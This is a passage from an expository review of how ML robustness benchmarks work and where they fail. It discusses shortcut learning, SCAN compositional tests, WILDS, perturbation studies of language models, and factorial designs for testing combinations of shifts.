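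Natural data can also overstate robustness. Unmodified pictures from a new hospital are more realistic than digits in reversed colours, but if they contain the same shortcut as the training data, a model can score well by using it. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in question answering. Some test sets from other sources were worse at revealing known shortcuts than an ordinary test set, partly because they shared those shortcuts with the training data.

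An artificial test can be more demanding because its designer decides what happens to the shortcut. In the Colored MNIST experiments of *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022), standard methods did well on the two domains where colour mostly matched the label and badly on the one where it mostly didn't. The difficulty comes from this reversal. When training also included a domain with misleading colour, the methods' worst accuracy came much closer to their typical accuracy. The difficulty also depends on the amount of training data. In a version of the task in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, an ordinarily trained network was 13 points less accurate under shift than one that saw only grey digits when both had 500 training images, but only 3 points less when they had 2,000.

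### How often do shortcuts reverse outside the laboratory?

A defender of natural benchmarks could reply that a test should reflect the changes a system will meet, and that complete reversals may be rare. Cows mostly stand on grass in both old and new photographs. On this view, which Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues attribute to Wenzel and colleagues (2022), a correlation that holds across the new data as a whole isn't spurious, and a model that uses it is using the evidence. The audit found few well-specified datasets, which is consistent with this reply. Researchers may have chosen their benchmarks badly, but it could also be that harmful reversals rarely occur naturally.

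The reply is convincing if only average accuracy matters, but it is weaker when the exceptions are the important cases. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will do well on data from any hospital that treats its patients, but will miss patients who haven't been diagnosed yet. This is dangerous even if the correlation between tubes and collapsed lungs doesn't reverse in the hospital's data as a whole.

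The better test depends on the purpose. Natural data from the intended setting give a better estimate of average performance there. Deliberately reversing a shortcut better shows how a model performs on the people or objects for whom the shortcut fails, provided the researcher picks a shortcut the model might really use. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break a correlation, which would combine some advantages of both tests.

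### Digits, chest X-rays and eye scans

A recent medical comparison allows a more direct test of whether an artificial benchmark ranks methods as real images do. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested ten training methods on three tasks with the same design. In each, a shortcut matched the label in 95% of the training images:

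- Handwritten digits, where the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and the shortcut is the thickness of the line.
- Chest X-rays, where the task is to detect fluid around the lungs and the shortcut is the patient's sex.
- Eye scans, where the task is to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) and the shortcut is a faint pattern that the researchers added to imitate noise from the scanner.

They then tested every model on the original test set, a balanced one, and an inverted one in which the shortcut indicated the wrong label in 95% of the images. The score is AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 50% is chance. The table shows results on the inverted sets for six of the ten methods.

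| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 88 | 46 | 74 |
| MMD | 91 | 49 | 82 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 |
| Adversarial classifier | 96 | 64 | 93 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 98 | 85 | 98 |

With rebalancing, the network sees the rare combinations more often during training. MMD and distance correlation are meant to keep task information separate from shortcut information, and the adversarial classifier is meant to remove the shortcut information altogether.

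The ten methods ranked in a similar order on the artificial digits and the medical images. Using the published averages, the rank correlation is about 0.98 between digits and X-rays and 0.89 between digits and eye scans. This is good evidence for defenders of artificial tests, and it fits Bell and colleagues' idea that tests of the same problem should agree. But all three tasks have a single shortcut of the same strength, which the researchers reversed in the same way, so the result is weak evidence about benchmarks with different kinds of shift.

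Results on the digits showed which method was best, but they were a poor guide to how well the methods would work on the X-rays. Distance correlation alone reached 92% on the digits but did no better than chance on the X-rays. Ordinary training fell by about as much, from 88% to 46%. A hospital therefore couldn't have used the digit results to judge whether the weaker methods were safe to use.

The original test sets would also have been misleading because they hide differences between methods. All ten methods scored 98% or 99% on the original eye scans, which lack the added pattern, but their scores differed by up to 24 points on the same scans with the pattern reversed.

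Whether a benchmark can separate methods also depends on how strong the shortcut is in training. On the digits, Müller and Berens found no substantial gain over ordinary training until the shortcut was right more than 85% of the time. At 95% most methods gained 5 to 10 points, and at 98% the best gained 25 to 30. Two researchers could therefore use the same digits, shortcut and methods and still disagree about whether any method helps, only because one chose 85% and the other 98%.

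## Language tasks: from artificial grammars to current models

SCAN, the best-known single-factor test for language, keeps the words the same and changes how they combine. Lake and Baroni (2017) built it from an artificial language of 13 words in *Generalization without systematicity*. Each of its 20,910 commands is paired with a sequence of actions, and a model given the command must write out that sequence exactly.

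| Command | Actions |
| --- | --- |
| jump | JUMP |
| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left after walk twice | WALK WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP |

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. They created several tests by varying which commands they left out of training. The table shows the best accuracy on four of these tests.

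| Test | What is new in the test commands | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | Nothing (a random split) | 99.8% |
| Length | Longer action sequences than in training | 20.8% |
| Turn left | "Turn left" combined with other words | 90.3% |
| Jump | "Jump" combined with other words | 1.2% |

In the jump test, a network sees "jump" only as a single-word command during training, along with commands like "walk twice" and "run twice". It must then carry out "jump twice", which a person would find trivial. A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), tested new combinations of words that had each appeared in other combinations during training. For example, training might include many commands with "around" and many with "right", but none with "around right".

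The jump score makes the networks look worse than they are. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings and colleagues (2018), including SCAN co-creator Baroni, observed that nothing in the training data indicates that "jump" is a verb like "walk". One of their networks got 12.5% of the jump commands right. Its accuracy rose to 58.2% when they added a single longer command containing "jump" to its training data, and to 99.6% with 32 such commands.

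### High scores without composition

SCAN can also make a network look better than it is. Bastings and colleagues noticed that a network can solve most commands by translating them in order, one phrase at a time, without tracking what it has already written. To test this, they removed the connections that feed a network its own previous output.

They also reversed the task. In this version, called NACS, the network reads the actions and writes a command that would produce them. "Walk and jump" and "jump after walk" are both correct for the same actions, so the choice between "and" and "after" depends on which verb the network has already written. The table compares the two versions of one network and includes results on ordinary translation. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

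| Test | Full network | Without its own output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SCAN, turn left | 59.1% | 90.8% |
| NACS, turn left | 55.9% | 16.9% |
| English to French | 32.1 BLEU | 30.2 BLEU |
| French to English | 37.5 BLEU | 35.9 BLEU |

A researcher who chose between these designs by their turn-left scores would have picked the one that translates worse. The advantage does not extend to all of SCAN, though, since the reduced network got only 0.7% of the jump commands right.

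Other researchers designed methods specifically for this kind of problem. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) describes how several of these methods reached perfect accuracy on SCAN by inferring its grammar as explicit symbolic rules. SCAN's makers generated it from about 20 rules, so methods that look for such rules suit it unusually well.

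*Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) compared models on SCAN and on CFQ, a set of English questions that a model must turn into database queries. The specialized architectures' gains on one benchmark did not transfer to others. Improvements to general-purpose architectures usually improved performance on new combinations, and pretraining on ordinary text helped but did not solve the problem.

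### From SCAN to real translation

In *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021), Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov carried out the most direct test of whether SCAN gains matter for real language. They made small changes to the Transformer rather than building a network for SCAN. The Transformer is the architecture behind most current language models, and it lets every word draw on every other word through a mechanism called attention. They borrowed two features from convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring words, because these networks had already reached 69.2% on the jump test. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reported that the convolutional networks' errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules.

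One is a gate, a learned number that controls how much attention contributes at each layer. The other is a bias toward nearby words, which they added by replacing attention with convolutions, limiting attention to a fixed distance, or learning a weight for each distance. In the table of results, the French column gives the percentage of correct noun–adjective pairs.

| Network | SCAN, jump (%) | SCAN, around right (%) | German to English (BLEU) | English to Nepali (BLEU) | French pairs (%) |
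| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard Transformer | 3.4 | 97.6 | 34.64 | 4.43 | 64 |
| Gate only | 17.2 | 85.2 | 34.28 | 4.36 | 70 |
| Gate and convolutions | 25.7 | 38.4 | 33.44 | 4.63 | 67 |
| Gate and fixed distance | 33.6 | 97.6 | 34.32 | 4.12 | 68 |
| Gate and learned distance | 43.0 | 92.6 | 34.66 | 5.01 | 73 |

All four changes raised the jump score at least fivefold, but none significantly improved German–English translation, where the training data are fairly plentiful and similar to the test sentences. The learned-distance version was the only one that did not make translation worse, so Chaabouni and colleagues used it for their main remaining experiments.

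With little training data, that version did better than the standard Transformer in all four translation directions tested (English to and from Nepali and Sinhala). The relative gains were 3.6% to 13.1%. These percentages make the improvement look somewhat better than it is, because the largest is a rise from 4.43 to 5.01 BLEU, and both scores indicate very poor translations.

The French test repeats the jump test with real sentences. French puts some adjectives before the noun (*nouvelle réponse*, "new response") and others after it (*réponse spécifique*, "specific response"). Chaabouni and colleagues chose eight nouns from European Parliament proceedings and filtered the training set so that each appeared with only one adjective, and so in only one order. The 659 test sentences pair the same nouns with familiar adjectives that require the other order. Because nobody altered the sentences,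 this is one of the rare natural shifts of a single factor.

The learned-distance version produced the expected noun and adjective in 73% of sentences, against 64% for the standard Transformer. In one sentence where the correct translation was *bonne solution*, the standard network wrote *solution adéquate*, replacing the adjective with one that fits the order it had seen for that noun. (The score counts this as an error even though the translation is acceptable, so it measures the handling of new combinations better than it measures translation quality.)

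The evidence on SCAN is therefore mixed. Gains on SCAN did not carry over to ordinary translation, but some carried over when data were scarce or the combinations were new, where one would expect a better way of combining words to help. Even in those settings, a high SCAN score did not guarantee better translation, since the fixed-distance version multiplied the jump score by ten but did worse than the standard Transformer in every low-data direction. Chaabouni and colleagues found the useful change only because they also checked ordinary translation.

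### Eighteen tests of the same skill

If tests of composition measure one general skill, they should rank models in a similar order. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, checked this with 18 splits of four datasets. Two of the datasets, SCAN and COGS, were generated from rules. COGS pairs English sentences with their logical meanings. In the other two, GeoQuery and Spider, a model must turn questions written by people into database queries.

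The six models were T5 and BART, both pretrained on large amounts of text; three networks trained from scratch; and Neural-BTG, which was designed to handle composition. The average rank correlation between two splits (Kendall's tau) was 0.22. Six models form 15 pairs, so two splits typically ranked about nine pairs of models in the same order, compared with the seven or eight expected from unrelated rankings. Repeating a test with new random starting points gave a correlation of 0.76, so randomness in training explains only part of the disagreement. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7.

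T5 and BART scored similarly on new combinations in COGS, at 82.9% and 78.6%, but on SCAN's jump test T5 scored 95.0% and BART 0.4%. Neural-BTG scored 0% on the jump test and 2.8% on COGS, but 53.5% on one GeoQuery split, close to a standard Transformer's 56.7%.

Sun and colleagues looked for the cause in three places:

- **Who wrote the data.** Splits of the human-written datasets had an average correlation of 0.54 with each other, compared with 0.22 among the synthetic ones and 0.19 between the two kinds. But the two human-written datasets also share a task (database queries) and a set of splitting methods, so human authorship may not be the reason they agree.
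- **The type of split.** Different splits of the same dataset agreed slightly more (0.38) than splits of the same type on different datasets (0.32). Even tests of one specific ability, coping with longer sequences, had an average correlation of only 0.16.
- **The words.** When the researchers replaced some words with meaningless strings, the pretrained models' accuracy fell sharply and that of the others did not. Pretrained models may therefore owe some of their success to having met the words before. The replacement changed the average agreement between splits only a little.

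Convergent validity requires tests of the same kind of composition to agree more closely than tests that only share a dataset, but these tests did not. Some of the closest agreements were between ordinary and compositional tests, such as the correlation of 0.84 between GeoQuery's random split and one of Spider's compositional splits. As with accuracy on the line in image recognition, a model's general quality explained some compositional results better than another compositional test did.

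### Language models and worked examples

Large language models later reached high scores on SCAN without training on it. In 2022, least-to-most prompting scored 99.7% with 14 worked examples in the prompt. The model first breaks a command such as "look around right thrice and walk twice" into simpler ones ("look right", "look around right" and so on), then solves them in turn, with its earlier answers added to the prompt.

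The researchers supplied the strategy of breaking commands up, so the score shows that the model could follow the strategy but not that it would have found it unaided. Drozdov and colleagues also explain why the method would not work unchanged on CFQ. English sentences are harder to divide, the necessary vocabulary does not fit in one prompt, and the translation of a phrase depends on its surroundings, whereas "walk twice" in SCAN always means WALK WALK.

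The redesigned method parses each sentence and chooses relevant examples for it. It scored 95% on CFQ, where the previous best was below 91%, and 99.2% on COGS, close to the best specialized method's 99.7%. The general idea carried over from SCAN, but people had to rework it for the new tasks.

### Training gains that shrink with distance

Developers widely use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to improve mathematical reasoning. In a more recent study, *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 44,785 problems and used a language model to place them in a space where problems with similar meanings lie close together. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five groups of 80 problems at increasing distances from the training set. The table shows the change in accuracy after training, in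 percentage points.

| Test problems | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest | +2.25 | +7.25 |
| Second | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| Third | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| Farthest | −3.75 | −2.50 |

The final reversal is uncertain because a loss of 2.5 points is two problems out of 80. The decline is more convincing because it continues through all five groups in both models. But distance in this space involves more than one factor. Faraway problems may differ in topic, wording and difficulty together, so the experiment can't show which difference removed the gain.

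An ordinary test set would not have revealed this. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, the larger model scored 91.7% after training on the training set and 91.9% after training on the test problems. Chen and colleagues infer that the two sets are too alike for the test to measure generalization. Another possible explanation is that models memorize few individual answers during this kind of training. On MATH, a harder collection, training on the test problems raised the smaller model's score by only 2.4 points.

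They also ran an artificial test in which each problem replaces one familiar rule with a false one. For example, a problem might use a rule that finds the number of divisors by adding certain values instead of multiplying them. The larger model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the altered ones, where it often applied the usual rule anyway. This is a weakness in following instructions, but the comparison covers only models already trained with reinforcement learning, so it does not show that this training caused the weakness.

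### Typos and second-language English

Small changes to a question still lowered the scores of leading models in early 2026. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and spacing changes lowered scores by several points, and that the drop was similar for Claude Opus 4.5 and for models with public weights. Paraphrases by a language model did comparatively little harm and sometimes raised scores.

The kind of change can matter more than its nominal strength. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), four models answered maths problems at five levels of perturbation. Accuracy fell gently up to the fourth level and then sharply at the fifth, where the strongest model, o4-mini, scored 65%, compared with 98% on the original problems. But the fifth level includes problems with impossible premises, on which every model failed almost completely.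 Recognising that a problem has no answer is a different skill from ignoring noise, so the sharp drop does not show that the models fail once ordinary noise becomes strong enough.

*Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such changes compound. The researchers rewrote questions in the simplified English of beginners from eight language backgrounds, added typos, or did both. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, averaged over the eight backgrounds, with typos at the highest rate. The "added" and "multiplied" columns are calculated as in the robot experiments. All figures are percentages.

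| Model | Original | Rewritten | Typos | Added | Multiplied | Both (observed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 70.4 | 80.8 | 65.5 | 66.4 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 67.2 | 77.3 | 60.9 | 62.2 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 56.4 | 62.6 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 50.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 69.2 | 48.6 | 50.1 | 29.5 | 35.1 | 42.2 |

For three of the four models, the multiplied single-factor results predict the combined result to within half a point. LLaMA-3-8B did better than predicted, probably because it was already doing so badly that a second change had less left to damage. (Liu and colleagues report a large interaction for ChatGPT-5.2 on this test, about 11 points, but their own accuracies imply one close to zero.)

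So single-factor tests were a good guide to combined performance here, which supports their defenders. They were a worse guide for open-ended conversation, where another language model graded the answers. ChatGPT-5.2 lost 0.47 points from rewriting and 0.22 from the heaviest typos. Averaged over all levels of typos, the combined loss was 0.21 points greater than the sum of the two separate losses. DeepSeek-V3.2 also lost more than the sum, while Qwen2.5-7B lost less.

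Robustness to rewriting also did little to predict robustness to typos. On a test of following precise instructions, rewriting lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score by less than 1 point, while heavy typos lowered it by 19.

A drop of 15 points for ChatGPT-5.2 is surprisingly large for rewriting that supposedly preserves meaning. Beginners' English has few words for technical ideas, so some rewritten questions may have lost information needed to answer them.

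### Measuring how new a test really is

Chen and colleagues measured how far their test problems were from the 2,000 used in reinforcement learning, but not how far they were from the much larger collection of text the models were pretrained on. Usually only a model's developer can measure that, and text collected from the web may well include examples from the shifted test distribution. SCAN, for example, has been public since 2017.

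In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) defend artificial tasks by arguing that only a researcher who controls the training data can measure how different a new problem is from everything the model has seen. Tests written after a model's training ended avoid direct copies, but they don't measure this difference.

The researchers' own task is program synthesis, in which a model sees 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and must write a formula that maps each input to its output. They listed about 7 million distinct formulas with up to six operations, such as addition, sine or square root. They measured the distance between formulas both by the structure of the code and by the shape of the formula's curve. This lets them choose test formulas with either a structure or a behaviour unlike anything in training.

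New behaviour did not lower accuracy, as the model's first attempt was correct 13.1% of the time for both familiar and new kinds of curve. New structure lowered accuracy from 18.8% to 13.0%, a relative drop of about 30%, and larger models did not close the gap. These two effects would have been very hard to separate with ordinary code and a web-trained model.

The same study shows that a single test score can mislead. A model trained on formulas chosen for varied behaviour got 30.5% right on test formulas chosen the same way, the best result in that experiment, but only about 10% on the other two test sets. A model trained on formulas chosen for variety in both structure and behaviour got about 19% on all three.

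Voigt and colleagues go further and suggest that large models often score high on coding benchmarks by interpolating between similar training examples. Their experiment is weak evidence for this because the models had at most eight layers, the language contained only simple arithmetic, and, unlike current coding models, none of them could reason step by step before answering. Full control over the training data let the researchers measure the distances, but it also limited them to models far smaller than the ones their claim is about.

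## What a broader evaluation has to measure

Researchers can fully control the training data only for small models, so evaluations of larger ones have to combine several weaker kinds of evidence. Each of the four inferences from a rising single-factor score needs its own measurement.

| Inference | What to measure | What to report | A bad result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gains on artificial data carry over to natural data | Accuracy on unmodified data from the intended use | Accuracy with and without the shift, before and after the intervention | The artificial score rises but the natural one does not |
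| Robustness to tested perturbations extends to untested ones | Accuracy on perturbations that developers have not seen | The gain on the public set and the gain on the hidden set | Most of the gain disappears on the hidden set |
| A model that copes with single factors copes with combinations | Accuracy under selected combinations | The joint result and the one that independent factors would give | The joint result is far below that prediction, or too low for the intended use |
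| A method that wins on one benchmark is a good general choice | The same methods on several benchmarks of the same problem | Every ranking, and how closely the rankings agree | Rankings differ much more between benchmarks than between repeats of one |

Testing on hidden perturbations requires an outside tester to hold the data, run the models and replace the set once developers learn what is in it. The tester should compare a method's gains on the hidden and public sets, not its raw scores, because the hidden set may simply be harder. Patch Gaussian did badly by this measure, losing almost all of its gain on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C.

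Agreement between benchmarks is hard to interpret without knowing how consistent each benchmark's results are across repeats. In Sun and colleagues' language experiments, repeats of the same test agreed far better than different tests did, so noise could not explain most of the disagreement between tests. It also makes sense to leave out benchmarks that fail Bell and colleagues' three requirements.

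### WILDS: ten tests from real applications

In *WILDS*, the main attempt to build robustness tests from real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with experts in each field and chose datasets by three criteria. The shift had to lower a standard model's performance substantially, the data split and performance measure had to match a real use, and the problem had to be solvable. To meet the last criterion, the training data come from several sources, such as different hospitals, and every example is labeled with its source.

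The table shows how ordinary training did. Scores are percentages, except for PovertyMap.

| Dataset | Task | What changes | Measure | Without shift | With shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photograph | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumours in tissue | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | Identify a genetic treatment from cell images | Experimental batch | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
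| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict biochemical test results | Molecular structure | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Find wheat heads in field photographs | Country | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Demographic group mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW | Classify land use from satellite images | Year and region | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
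| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | Country, urban or rural | Correlation | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | Predict star ratings from reviews | Reviewer | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | Complete program code | Code repository | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

(Macro F1 gives every species equal weight, so rare animals count as much as common ones. For CivilComments and Amazon, the score without shift is the average over all groups or reviewers.)

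The scores without shift had to account for how hard each test was. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and individual plants are harder to distinguish in dense wheat, so a model might do worse in a new country even if it had trained there. To separate this difficulty from the effect of the shift, Koh and colleagues trained a second model for four of the datasets on a mixture that included data from the new setting, then tested both models on the same images.

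They left out a dataset of police stops in New York for the same reason. Accuracy varied greatly between racial groups and locations, but training specifically on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the differences, so the shift had not caused them.

The three specialized methods tested, Group DRO, CORAL and IRM, rarely helped. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 56.0% to 70.0%, but the only improvement on the other nine datasets was CORAL's 1.8-point gain on iWildCam. IRM halved the iWildCam score to 15.1.

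WILDS also contains natural examples of shifts that occur together. On FMoW, accuracy differed between regions only when the images also came from later years, so a test of regions alone would have shown no difference. On Amazon, by contrast, moving to new reviewers did not widen the differences between reviewers. Koh and colleagues recommend testing the combinations that occur in practice.

WILDS includes only shifts that cause large drops in performance, so it can't show how often natural shifts do harm. Some natural shifts don't cause a large drop. In *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, a set of slides from the WILDS team, David, Kundaje and colleagues report that the change from day to night in a collection of driving scenes caused no substantial drop if the training set was varied enough.

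### WILDS scores since 2020

WILDS 2.0, the one update mentioned on the benchmark's website, added unlabelled data to eight of the datasets and kept the labelled data and measures the same. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues found in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* that methods designed to use unlabelled data had limited success.

Scores have improved, mainly through pretraining. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that one of the smaller versions of CLIP, after ordinary further training on iWildCam, scored 47.2 on familiar cameras and 35.6 on new ones. Koh and colleagues' model had scored 47.0 and 31.0. Because the scores on familiar cameras are almost identical, the gain of nearly five points on new cameras looks like effective robustness and not just better classification. The best method in the 2026 comparison,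 which limits how much training can change CLIP's internal features, reached 49.6 and 38.1. On FMoW, worst-region accuracy rose from 32.3% in 2020 to 42.8%.

The choice of network matters more than the choice of training method. Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, an online collection of published results, lists a 2022 score of 46 on new cameras for a larger version of CLIP trained with a method called FLYP. In the 2026 comparison, FLYP scored only 36.6 with the smaller version. Reporting the 46 as a success for FLYP would credit the training method with a gain that came from the larger network.

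Small gains on these datasets are hard to trust. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* found that minor changes to training settings improved the FMoW baseline by a relatively large margin, and that validation scores on iWildCam only weakly predicted test scores. Testing on one new source of data is also not enough. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a tumour classifier with ordinary training was right on 96.6% of Camelyon17 images from familiar hospitals, 78.7% from one new hospital and 67.3% from another. Testing at either new hospital alone would have given a misleading estimate of accuracy at the other.

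Researchers still use WILDS, though not always in comparable ways. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) follows the official iWildCam splits but uses a lighter set-up, and warns that its results do not reproduce the leaderboard's. In September 2026, Vadlamani and colleagues could not reach the benchmark's download server.

### The cost of testing combinations

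Natural data contain whatever combinations happened to occur, so testing a chosen combination usually means creating it. This becomes expensive quickly. Even if each of THE COLOSSEUM's fourteen factors could only be on or off, they would form 91 pairs and 16,384 subsets. With 25 attempts at each of 20 tasks, as in the original experiment, all the pairs would take 45,500 attempts and all the subsets more than 8 million. (The true numbers are somewhat lower because some factors don't apply to every task.)

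The cheapest saving is to leave out combinations that never occur in use. A delivery robot may meet fog at night but not fresh snow in a heatwave. For the rest, researchers can use a fractional factorial design, a standard method from statistics that tests a carefully chosen fraction of the subsets. With three factors, for example, it can replace eight runs with four:

| Run | Fog | Moved camera | New background |
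| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Off | Off | On |
| 2 | On | Off | Off |
| 3 | Off | On | Off |
| 4 | On | On | On |

Each factor is on in two runs and off in two, and every pair of factors appears in all four on/off combinations. To estimate the effect of fog, the researcher compares runs 2 and 4 with runs 1 and 3. Each of the other two factors is on in one run of each group, so their separate effects cancel.

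Testing only four combinations makes some effects impossible to separate. The background is new exactly when fog and the moved camera are both on or both off, as in runs 1 and 4. If those runs go badly, the cause could be the new background or an interaction between fog and the moved camera.

Larger designs remove some of this ambiguity. For fourteen factors, 16 runs are enough to estimate each factor's effect if no factors interact. With 32 runs, the estimates stay correct even if pairs interact, though researchers can't tell which pairs do. With 256 runs, they can also estimate all 91 pairwise interactions, if no interaction involves more than two factors.

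With one attempt per task in each run, the 256-run design takes 5,120 attempts, while testing the pairs one by one takes 45,500. Each setting of a pair still gets more attempts, 1,280 compared with 500, because every attempt provides information about all the factors.

However, about half the factors are on in a typical run, so a fragile robot policy might fail almost every time, leaving too few successes to show which factors matter. PerAct, for example, succeeded in only 6.4% of attempts with everything changed. The analysis also has to use a suitable scale, such as the logarithm of the success rate. Otherwise, factors that each independently remove a share of the successes will seem to interact.

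A worst-case search looks directly for harmful combinations. A simple version starts with the most damaging single factor, adds whichever other factor does the most further damage, and continues until all fourteen are on. This takes 105 tests. It can miss a pair of shortcuts that changes predictions only when both are reversed, because testing each factor alone shows no effect from either one.

Searching for the worst pair also tends to exaggerate how badly a policy fails. Suppose a policy's true success rate is 50% under every one of the 91 pairs and each pair gets 25 attempts. The worst pair will typically score around 25% by chance alone. Researchers should repeat the worst combination with fresh attempts before reporting it. Even a confirmed worst case is weak evidence of typical performance, and users may never encounter that combination.

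Measuring each example's margin can save the most work, because adding up the drops from single edits predicts the margin under any combination of edits. With fourteen factors, that takes fifteen tests per picture (one unedited and one for each edit) instead of the 16,384 needed to test every combination. In simulations by Alavi, this additive rule disagreed with the fitted linear classifier in 0.39% of 7,680 checks, all where the margin was near zero. But the prediction will be wrong if the factors interact, and a robot policy's internal scores may not indicate how close an attempt came to failing.

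These methods work best together. Margins or single tests can show which factors matter, a fractional design can check those factors for interactions, and new trials can confirm the worst combinations.

### Right once or right every time

All these scores could still be averages over single attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could answer easy questions correctly every time. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. One question shows several mugs of coffee and asks how many of the mugs at the front aren't steaming. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the variants change the wording, the objects or the layout.

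The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest model whose results Kelly and colleagues plot scored 18.6% on this stricter measure, although it could solve nearly every family at least once.

A score from one try per question cannot show how errors are distributed. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors at random, will answer four questions in a row correctly about 89% of the time and sixteen in a row about 61% of the time. Another model with the same average might always fail on the same 3% of questions and never on the rest. The second model is easier to use safely because its users can learn which questions to avoid.

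Models may also share weaknesses. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, traced 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models to visual perception. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. A second model checking the first would therefore catch fewer mistakes than if their errors were independent.

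The 85.8% does not estimate how reliable these models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also looked for failures that would seem absurd to people. Each original question tests a single ability, so the exam, like other one-factor tests, can't show what happens when a task requires several abilities at once. Only about 20% of the prompts are public, though, which makes it harder for developers to train for the exam.

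### Can any benchmark measure general robustness?

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no benchmark can measure general ability. It compares benchmarks that claim to do so to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum's rooms are an arbitrary selection, and its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Any dataset is similarly finite and reflects its makers' choices. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. The tasks in GLUE, a well-known test of language understanding, came from an informal survey of its makers' colleagues.

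If Raji and colleagues are right, adding more tests would not turn a benchmark into a measure of general robustness. Their argument applies to WILDS as much as to ImageNet-C, since neither ten applications nor fifteen corruptions cover every kind of shift. It is a good reason to stop describing any score as general robustness, but it does not rule out measuring robustness for a particular use. Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks for specific tasks with a clear context. For broader questions, they suggest other methods, including audits, error analysis and separate results for different groups of people.

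They also object to averaging across datasets, following Kiri Wagstaff. An accuracy of 80% might be enough for classifying irises, but deciding whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat requires at least 99%. Averaging gives a percentage point the same weight in both tasks.

An average also hides which abilities or factors a model handles badly. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, models' accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, even as overall accuracy rose. GPT-6-Astra scored lower than Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colours and at linking abstract concepts to images, so a buyer who needed either ability could choose the wrong model by looking only at overall accuracy.

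### A profile of scores for a stated use

A reasonable compromise is to state the intended use and report several scores for it separately. A hospital choosing a tumour classifier might ask for its accuracy at each of several hospitals whose data it was not trained on, its accuracy for the patient group on which it does worst, and its results when the tissue stain and the scanner both change. The hospital might also ask how often the classifier gives the same answer when a technician scans a slide twice.

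A profile has its own problems. Developers can advertise the best rows, and with twenty rows, one or two may change noticeably by chance. The hospital also still has to make a single decision from all the rows. It can deal with much of this by setting a minimum for each score before testing starts and rejecting any classifier that misses one, however good its average is.

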